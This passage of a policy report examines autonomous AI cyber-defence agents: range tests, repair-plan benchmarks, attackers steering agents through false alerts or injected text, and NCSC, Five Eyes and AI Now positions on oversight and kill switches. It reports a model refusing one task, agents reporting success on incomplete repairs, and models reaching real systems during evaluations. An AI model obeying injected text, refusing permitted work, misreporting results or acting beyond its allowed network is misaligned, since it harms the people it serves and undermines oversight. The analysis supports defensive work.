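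Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the agent's blocks separately from the product's. Switching off the product's automatic feature would isolate the agent's effect, but the test would differ from how customers normally use the product. Prinos and Brush tested only one product, and they work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool. The laboratory had no real users, so the block counts do not show how much work people would have lost.

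### Two hours on a network of 37 machines

The Swedish team of Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues measured that loss more directly in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026). They tested defenders on a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines built for exercises and tests. Theirs had 37 virtual machines, on which simulated employees sent e-mails and opened files while an automated attacker tried to spread for two hours. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut a machine down or cut its traffic to other parts of the network.

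An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the defender's cost was the sum of

- confidentiality + integrity, for each machine the attacker controlled;
- availability, for each machine the defender had shut down;
- half of availability, for each machine the defender had isolated.

An office computer had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defenders lost 7 points for each step the attacker controlled it and 5 for each step it was shut down. If *p* is the probability that the attacker would otherwise take it over, shutting it down first loses fewer points on average only when 7*p* > 5, or *p* > 0.71, leaving aside the risk to other machines. The defenders had no command to switch a machine back on, so if they shut down an office computer by mistake at the start, they would lose 5 points in each of 240 steps, or 1,200 in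 all.

The researchers compared two learned defenders with a fixed rule that responded to every relevant alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. One learned defender trained with accurate alerts, and the other with 1% false and 1% missing alerts. The focused attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose targets more randomly. The results are average costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better.

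| Defender | Damage by focused attacker | Cost of responses to focused attacker | Total, focused attacker | Total, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts in training | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, imperfect alerts in training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
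| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained with accurate alerts limited the focused attacker's damage most, but it had the highest total cost because it shut down or isolated so many machines. Doing nothing had the lowest total cost against this attacker. Even the people did slightly worse than doing nothing on average, though only three of them faced this attacker and one did better.

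The choice of ratings affects this ranking. Compared with doing nothing, the better learned defender prevented 1,228 points of damage by the focused attacker, but its responses incurred a penalty of 4,157 points. Damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the defender to be worth using. Against the exploring attacker, the same defender prevented 7,843 points of damage and incurred a penalty of 5,565, so it was worth using under the existing ratings.

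False alerts explain much of the penalty. The better of the learned defenders had a total penalty of 3,214 against the focused attacker without simulated employees, and the employees' ordinary work raised it to 5,812. With employees present, each type of alert appeared falsely in 3.3% of steps on average, more than three times the rate in training. Nyberg and colleagues measured the 3.3% rate with no attacker or defender running. They did not report how the defenders behaved without an attack, the condition QinetiQ uses to reveal damage caused by the defender itself.

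Tests on the range suggested that the learned defenders could handle some changes to the network. They recognised machines by type, not individually, and removing some of a set of three machines before an episode did not significantly change their penalties. But none of the three was on the focused attacker's route, so this change was milder than those in *Beyond CAGE*.

### Faults that appeared only on the range

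Several problems arose that a simulator could easily have hidden. The first version of the isolation command stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the defender assumed they had worked. Simulated employees also switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

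Another fault nearly distorted the results when the attack tool stopped working properly and the researchers attributed its poor performance to good defence. They noticed the mistake only when the defender that did nothing also appeared to succeed. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to confirm that the tool worked.

The machine where the attacker started also lacked monitoring software because of a mistake that went unnoticed throughout the evaluation. The defenders could neither see nor disconnect that machine, whereas in their training simulator they could shut the attacker out completely. Even so, the range was large for this kind of research. Nyberg and colleagues found a handful of earlier studies that had tested learned defenders on virtual machines, all on networks of fewer than ten machines.

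### Plans for cleaning up a compromised machine

After stopping an intrusion, defenders still have to remove everything the intruder installed. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 language models on this task, using ten compromised cloud machines. Each model received a copy of the machine's disk and the alerts from a security product, then wrote reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the damage. Between 60% and 70% of the attacker's actions had left traces on the disk but triggered no alert.

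Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten machines. At each one, a model could earn up to three points for detecting a problem and two for planning the repair. Three language models graded the answers, and their scores closely matched those of a human expert on a sample of 60 checkpoints.

No model achieved complete detection and repair on any machine. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but this excludes one of the ten machines, which it refused to work on. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. These were the newest models from their companies in the test, and stronger ones have appeared since.

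Most of the planning points the models lost were for incomplete repairs rather than wrong ones. A plan might remove a malicious program but leave stolen passwords unchanged, or miss a scheduled task that would bring the program back. The models also rarely recommended checking that normal services still worked after the clean-up. An agent that carried out such a plan could leave the intruder a way back in and break a service, yet still report success.

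Written guidance helped the models, though not in every case. Wang and colleagues gave some models a general procedure from a professional response team, without any facts about the ten machines. With the procedure, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83% on one machine. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another, perhaps because the model stopped looking once it had completed the listed steps.

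Nobody carried out the plans, so the benchmark cannot show how much service a repair would interrupt or whether an agent would notice that a command had failed.

### Restarting at the pace of the attack

A restart is a simpler repair because it needs no diagnosis. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO's software protects web applications that run in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and what it needs to run. Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers, regularly checks whether each one is healthy. When TNO's software detects an intruder gaining access and then running malicious code, it makes the health check fail, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy.

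The team ran two kinds of attack ten times each and repeated the attack once within every run. The software detected every attack, and the restart removed any malicious code. On average, the software detected the first attack in 3.2 seconds for one kind and 3.8 for the other, and the restarts took 9.1 and 9.6 seconds.

The harder question is how often to check. Frequent checks use more computing power, while rare ones give an infection time to spread. Gijsen and colleagues modelled an application with four containers and required an average of three to be running and uninfected. In a simplified version of the problem, where infections do not spread, a container's availability is

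*T* / (*T* + *D* + *R*),

where *T* is the time the attacker needs to infect it, *D* the delay before the software responds and *R* the restart time. If *T* is 60 seconds and *R* is 10, availability stays at 75% or above as long as *D* is at most 10 seconds. If *T* is ten minutes, *D* can be as long as 190 seconds.

In the full model, malware can also spread from one container to the next within about 15 seconds, which sharply shortens these limits. The interval has to be about 3 seconds if the attacker needs a minute to infect a container, and about 18 seconds if the attacker needs ten minutes. A fixed interval will therefore be needlessly short against a slow attacker or too long against a fast one, so Gijsen and colleagues suggest that software adjust it to the pace of the attack.

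The interval in the model includes detection time, which was 3.2 to 3.8 seconds in the experiments. That is longer than the 3-second setting, so the defence would probably need faster detection to meet its target in the fastest case. The interval results also come only from the model. The experiments did not include four copies of the web server, and the researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand instead of using an AI attacker.

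Repeated attacks exposed another limit. After five restarts, Kubernetes began to delay further ones, as it does with any program that keeps crashing. TNO's own software also ignored a repeat of the same attack technique for 60 seconds. These pauses prevent a defender from restarting a service endlessly, but they also give a persistent attacker more time. Removing the pauses would not stop the attacks, because a restart leaves the flaw in place and the attacker can use it again.

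Gijsen and colleagues found that the defence components that carry alerts need their own access controls, because an intruder might otherwise exploit the healing mechanism. They also want a supervisor to be able to switch the system to monitoring only, or return it to an approved configuration, at any time.

### What the tests cover

| Study | Stopping the attack | Service kept running | Needless responses | Reversibility | Attacker who targets the defender |
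|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolk and colleagues | Part of one total | Penalties for restorations and for disruption of the factory server | Not counted separately | Not measured | Not tested; one attacker was unfamiliar |
| Dudman and Bull | Part of one total | Users' access to services is part of the same total | Counts all actions, but not which were needless | Not measured | Not tested |
| QinetiQ | Compares attacks with and without the defender | Mission success | Runs the defender with no attack; no published figures | Recovery from attacks, but not from the defender's mistakes | Not described |
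| Prinos and Brush | Blocked attack steps | Not measured | Found a rule that triggered mostly on ordinary activity | Not scored; users needed manual release | Not tested |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Cost of machines under the attacker's control | Cost of machines shut down or isolated | Shows the added cost when employees cause false alerts | Not measured; defenders could not undo a response | Not tested |
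| Wang and colleagues | Grades detection and written repair plans | Grades whether plans consider it; nobody ran the plans | Not measured | Not measured | Not tested |
| Gijsen and colleagues | Detection and removal in repeated attacks | Modelled share of working containers | Not measured | Measures restart time | Not tested; the attacker returned but did not try to mislead |

The last column is almost empty because researchers have mostly studied manipulation and lost service separately. Tests of prompt injection and of limits outside the model include attackers who target the defender, but they usually score a label, a recommendation or an intercepted command. The studies in the table use conditions closer to those of a working network, but none planted false signs of an attack on healthy machines and measured how much service the defender then interrupted.

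## How much authority governments and experts would give these agents

Governments and experts lack good measurements of the harm a deceived defence agent would do, but they have still had to decide how much authority to give these agents. Most would let an agent act alone where a mistake would do little harm, but they disagree about how much more authority to give it and how soon.

### The 2023 call for thresholds

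In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (June 2023), a joint study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, Lohn, Knack and colleagues asked policymakers to set thresholds for authorising these agents. A threshold would set how capable and trustworthy an agent must be before it may make decisions at a given level of risk. For example, a company might let an agent isolate laptops by itself once it had isolated fewer than one in a thousand healthy laptops during a month's trial, and set a much stricter limit for servers.

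Lohn and colleagues suggested that the thresholds could resemble the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars and vary with the threat. A single level for the whole agent would be too crude, since the same agent may be able to take actions as different as collecting a log file and restoring a server.

Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. They used interviews with experts to draw up requirements for a trustworthy one. Operators must be able to see what the agent is doing, redirect or stop it, and review its decisions and reasons afterwards. The agent must also resist theft and compromise, adapt to new threats, and work on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

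Their main example of the harm caused by slow responses was HermeticWiper, which deletes software that a computer needs to start. Russia used it against Ukrainian computers just before the invasion of February 2022. Engineers analysed it and published ways to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. An agent could have shortened that delay only on machines where somebody had installed it and supplied the new detection data.

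### Three forms of human oversight

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements, which Turner describes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*:

- *Approval before action*, or "human in the loop": the agent proposes a response and a person accepts or rejects it.
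- *Supervision with power to intervene*, or "human on the loop": the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it.
- *Operation without review*, or "human out of the loop": the agent acts and nobody checks.

| Form of oversight | When an attacker has made a harmful response look reasonable | When events outrun the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The reviewer can stop it, but only with evidence that the attacker did not influence | The response waits while the attack continues |
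| Supervision with power to intervene | The response takes effect, and the supervisor can limit the damage after noticing the mistake | The agent acts in time, but the supervisor may see only finished actions |
| Operation without review | Only technical limits can stop it | Nobody delays a correct response or interrupts a run of wrong ones |

If an attacker has staged the logins on the accounts laptop, rereading the log won't help the analyst much, but calling the laptop's owner might. Approval therefore works best when the reviewer has time and a separate way to check.

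The designer must also decide what the agent does if nobody answers. The fictional agent Blue-17 waited about ten seconds for advice and then acted. With that default, an attacker who keeps the reviewers busy can get a harmful response through without approval. If the agent waits indefinitely instead, the attacker can delay a correct response in the same way.

Supervision can reduce the loss from a mistake, and the agent can then reasonably act on weaker evidence. In the laptop example, isolating a clean laptop causes a loss of 20 and isolating a compromised one avoids a loss of 80, so the threshold is 0.2. If a supervisor notices the mistake early and reconnects the laptop, reducing the loss to 5, the threshold falls to 5/85, or about 0.06. But if the staged logins also convince the supervisor, the loss is still 20, and the lower threshold has made the agent easier to provoke. If the agent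 deletes something that has no backup, the supervisor can't reduce the loss by reacting quickly.

The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent at once. Turner reports that this may mean cutting the agent's access to the network and the underlying model, as well as stopping the program. Halting a defence agent prevents further mistakes but leaves its earlier blocks and isolations in place, so staff also need a record of those actions and a way to reverse them.

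### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance, which appears on the website of Australia's agency, ASD's ACSC, covers agents built on language models in general, including those that do no security work.

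ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Under their guidance, an organisation should classify each action by its likely impact and how easily staff could reverse it. A person must approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions are high-impact.

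Under these rules, an agent could collect more data from the laptop without approval, and a company might also class isolating one ordinary laptop as low-risk. Restoring a server would normally need approval. The agencies set no numerical limit on wrongful actions, so each organisation still has to set for itself the thresholds that Lohn and colleagues requested.

Two of the recommended safeguards could be weaker against an attacker who manipulates telemetry. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. But agents that read the same false record may all agree on the wrong response, as with the voting schemes the NATO workshop considered. The agencies also want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the case to a person. That is sensible for most office software, but an attacker may gain time by making a real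 attack look ambiguous.

In a summary that New Business reprinted, the NCSC also says that before an organisation connects an agent to real systems, it should settle who owns the agent, who approves its access and who can stop it. The people responsible should have the power and the incentive to intervene. If managers blame a supervisor for outages but not for missed attacks, the supervisor will tend to stop too many of the agent's responses, and a supervisor with the reverse incentive will tend to let too many through.

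The interim advice from August is harder to apply to a defence agent. Turner reports that the NCSC wants agents to work inside sandboxes, closed environments that control what they can reach, with network access denied by default. A response agent has to reach the machines it protects, so its sandbox needs openings to many of them. The NCSC also suggests that organisations might first run agents during office hours, when more people can watch, and extend the hours once the controls have proved effective. This is a careful way to begin, but one of the best reasons to have an autonomous defender is that it can respond to attacks at night, when few analysts are at work.

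### Cyber Shield and the case for wider autonomy

The British government wants to go further over time. In 2026, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, called for defensive AI that works at "machine speed". Computer Weekly reports that the government wants such technology to find and repair software flaws.

In July the NCSC announced a plan for a national system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, red agents would probe systems for weaknesses while blue agents defended them in real time. The organisations that own the systems would control both. The NCSC argues that attackers with AI can study a target and find its flaws in minutes rather than weeks, which could overwhelm defenders who rely on people for every step.

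The NCSC listed six functions the system needs. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of flaws does not. The agency says some functions require significant progress in research. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* also describes agents identifying threats before they progress to automated repair. The NCSC plans to test the system with government and critical industries first, but has set no timetable.

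The agents would also share information between organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* explains. A warning from one hospital could protect many others within seconds. But if an attacker deceived the first hospital's agent, the false conclusion could spread just as fast. The receiving agents would therefore need access to the evidence behind a warning before acting on it.

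TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* makes a blunter case for autonomy, arguing that defenders must match attackers' agents with "equally agentic defenses" and divide the work of finding and fixing flaws among many of them. These agents need detailed knowledge of a company's software, which the company would have to provide through new data systems. An agent that knows which services depend on a server can choose a less disruptive response, but the same knowledge would be valuable to an intruder who compromised the agent.

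Some companies have a commercial interest in this side of the debate. CrowdStrike, whose figures on the speed of intrusions support the case for autonomy, sells automated defences. The NCSC has invited leading AI laboratories to help develop Cyber Shield, and those laboratories would gain customers if governments adopted agents widely. These interests don't disprove the figures on attack speed, but they are a reason to ask for results from independent tests, including the number of healthy machines an agent disrupted.

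### The NCSC's "inconvenient truth"

In September 2026, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders could not simply copy the attackers. The post begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, such as malware contacting its owner, and can keep trying until it gets one. A defender often has no such signal, even when isolating a system seems to have worked.

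Defenders also risk more from failure than attackers do. A failed attack may achieve nothing, but a failed defensive action affects a system that people are using. Chismon's examples are a firewall rule that breaks a business function and a software fix that takes down the VPN, the protected connection staff use to reach a company's network from outside. Losing the VPN could be especially hard to fix if the administrators also depend on it. For some company directors, Chismon writes, the main difference between an attack and a botched defence is that they can phone the defenders to complain.

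Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He calls this an inconvenient truth. He doesn't reject autonomous defence, and his own agency is building Cyber Shield, but he thinks making autonomous actions safe enough is still an unsolved research problem. In the meantime, he says, organisations should keep improving their security by ordinary means.

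The NCSC proposes five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, predictability and reversibility, and the criticality of what it affects. Woollacott (2026) reports in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that organisations should look for the lowest-risk actions before deciding what to adopt.

| Factor | Isolating one ordinary laptop | Restoring the server that checks passwords |
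|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user | Everyone who logs in |
| Impact | Stops that person's work | May stop the whole company's work |
| Criticality | Usually low | Very high |
| Predictability | Fairly good | Depends on the backup and on other systems |
| Reversibility | Quick if a management connection stays open | Hard if changes since the backup are lost |

The ratings in the table are illustrative, not the NCSC's own. The laptop is a much better candidate for automation on these ratings, but if an agent reads text written by attackers, the decision also has to take into account who could have written the evidence for the action. An attacker can also provoke a low-risk action many times, so Agent-Lock has a budget for disruptive actions.

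Chismon suggests starting with AI that summarises threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) for analysts. A summary cannot take a server offline, but Pandey and Bhujang found that injected text can easily distort one. This use is therefore low-risk only if analysts check the original material before they act on a summary or dismiss a threat.

### AI Now's case against relying on agents

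The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, would not give these agents even that much authority. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested Anthropic and OpenAI agents on checking unfamiliar software for security problems, a defensive task that the companies advertise. They showed that the software's supplier could make the agent run harmful commands on the user's computer despite the agent's existing safeguards.

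Milanov and Khlaaf argue that developers cannot cure the confusion of data with instructions within the model itself. The institute therefore advises against agents that read untrusted material if any of the following is also true:

- the agent can run any command it chooses;
- it has access to security-critical systems;
- other software processes its output without cleaning it first;
- people or programs use its output to make decisions that affect safety or security.

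Almost every language-model defence agent meets at least one of these conditions. The last condition also applies to the summaries Chismon recommends as a first step, if analysts rely on them for important decisions.

The institute does not think human approval solves the problem. People under time pressure tend to trust a machine's suggestion, and those who get many approval requests start accepting them without much thought. In Canale's simulation, human reviewers contained more attacks than the automatic system, but that does not show how tired analysts would behave on a night shift.

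AI Now's experiment is strong evidence against letting an agent use a computer freely while it reads a stranger's code. It is weaker evidence against an agent limited to a few reversible actions, which the experiment did not test. The institute accepts that less autonomy would give attackers fewer opportunities, but expects organisations would still struggle to solve a problem that comes from the model's design.

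### Where they disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how much harm delay causes. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects the idea that defenders need AI because attackers have it, and points out that attacks spread by themselves long before language models. WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files in 2017, reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers without anyone directing its spread. It encrypted files on only a couple of hundred thousand of them because somebody activated a built-in switch that turned the program off. The flaw it used already had a fix, and installing that fix earlier would have helped many victims more than a faster response.

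WannaCry repeated one method, however, and an AI attacker may change its method when a defence stops it. As of July 2026, the NCSC had not seen a fully autonomous attack carry out every stage of a real intrusion, according to SecurityWeek. By November, Google had described what its analysts believed was the first such attack. That month the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December it described a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability in a further post. The case for preparing faster defences is therefore stronger than it was in the summer.

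The harm from delay also depends on the task. Fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it usually leaves time for review. An hour's review would have added only about 0.1% to the 39 days that patching took on average in 2018. Review becomes difficult when there are many fixes, since reviewing a thousand for an hour each would take one person about 25 working weeks. An intruder who is already moving between machines leaves much less time, so it is easier to justify acting first and reviewing afterwards.

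Governments and experts agree more on making agents' actions reversible. The Five Eyes agencies put reversibility ahead of efficiency, the NCSC includes it among its five factors, and even someone who supports giving agents wide autonomy has reason to prefer a temporary block over a deletion. In practice, though, reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm it caused.

They disagree most about how far to trust safeguards. The NCSC accepts that attackers may get past the protections built into a model, and recommends adding technical limits and monitoring outside it. AI Now sees the same weakness but concludes that critical systems should not depend on the model at all. The choice depends on how much damage an attacker could still do after misleading the model. If software outside the model lets the agent isolate only five ordinary laptops an hour, an organisation can estimate the worst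 case and may accept it. If the agent can change any firewall in a power station, the worst case is much harder to estimate, and AI Now's advice is safer.

### Responses outside the defender's own network

The positions so far all concern what an agent may do to systems its owner controls. A defender might also want an agent to disable the machine an attack appears to come from, or to delete stolen files from it. These countermeasures, often called "hacking back", carry risks that a company's internal rules on approval and reversibility do not address.

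The agent may identify the wrong machine. Attackers can forge addresses, rent servers that later pass to someone else, and work through computers they have taken over. MalwareTech describes how later versions of the Emotet malware replied to e-mails from a victim's own inbox. The apparent sender was another victim, so an agent that disabled the sending computer would have harmed that person rather than the attacker.

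Most of the loss from striking the wrong machine also falls on someone other than the agent's owner. Suppose a correct strike avoids a loss of 80, while a wrong one causes a loss of 10 to the defender, in apologies and legal fees, and 400 to a hospital that owns the machine. If the defender counted only its own losses, it would strike whenever the probability of having the right target exceeded 10/90, or about 0.11. Counting the hospital's loss as well raises the threshold to 410/490, or about 0.84. The defender rarely knows what else the machine does, so it cannot confidently make even this rough estimate.

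The law is usually a firmer barrier. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and neither has a general exception for victims who strike back. A company can approve its own agent's plan, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the other machine's owner. Lohn and colleagues listed liability and criminal responsibility among the policy problems of autonomous defence, and wanted audit logs that could help show afterwards whether an agent's actions were lawful and proportionate.

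An agent can also cross the boundary when nobody intends it to. Martin reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. These incidents show why an instruction to stay within a network needs technical enforcement, although they did not involve defence agents responding to attackers. The NCSC also recommends making an agent's outgoing traffic easy to identify, so that anyone who receives it can find out who is responsible.

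A mistaken countermeasure against a computer in another country could start a wider conflict. If an agent at a British energy company disabled a server abroad, the foreign government might not know whether the company or the British state had ordered it. Two automated defenders could also misclassify each other's responses as attacks and keep retaliating before anyone understood how the exchange began. An agent can avoid these risks by blocking the hostile connection at the edge of its own network and passing the evidence to the service provider or the police, who can seek legal authority to act on the other machine.
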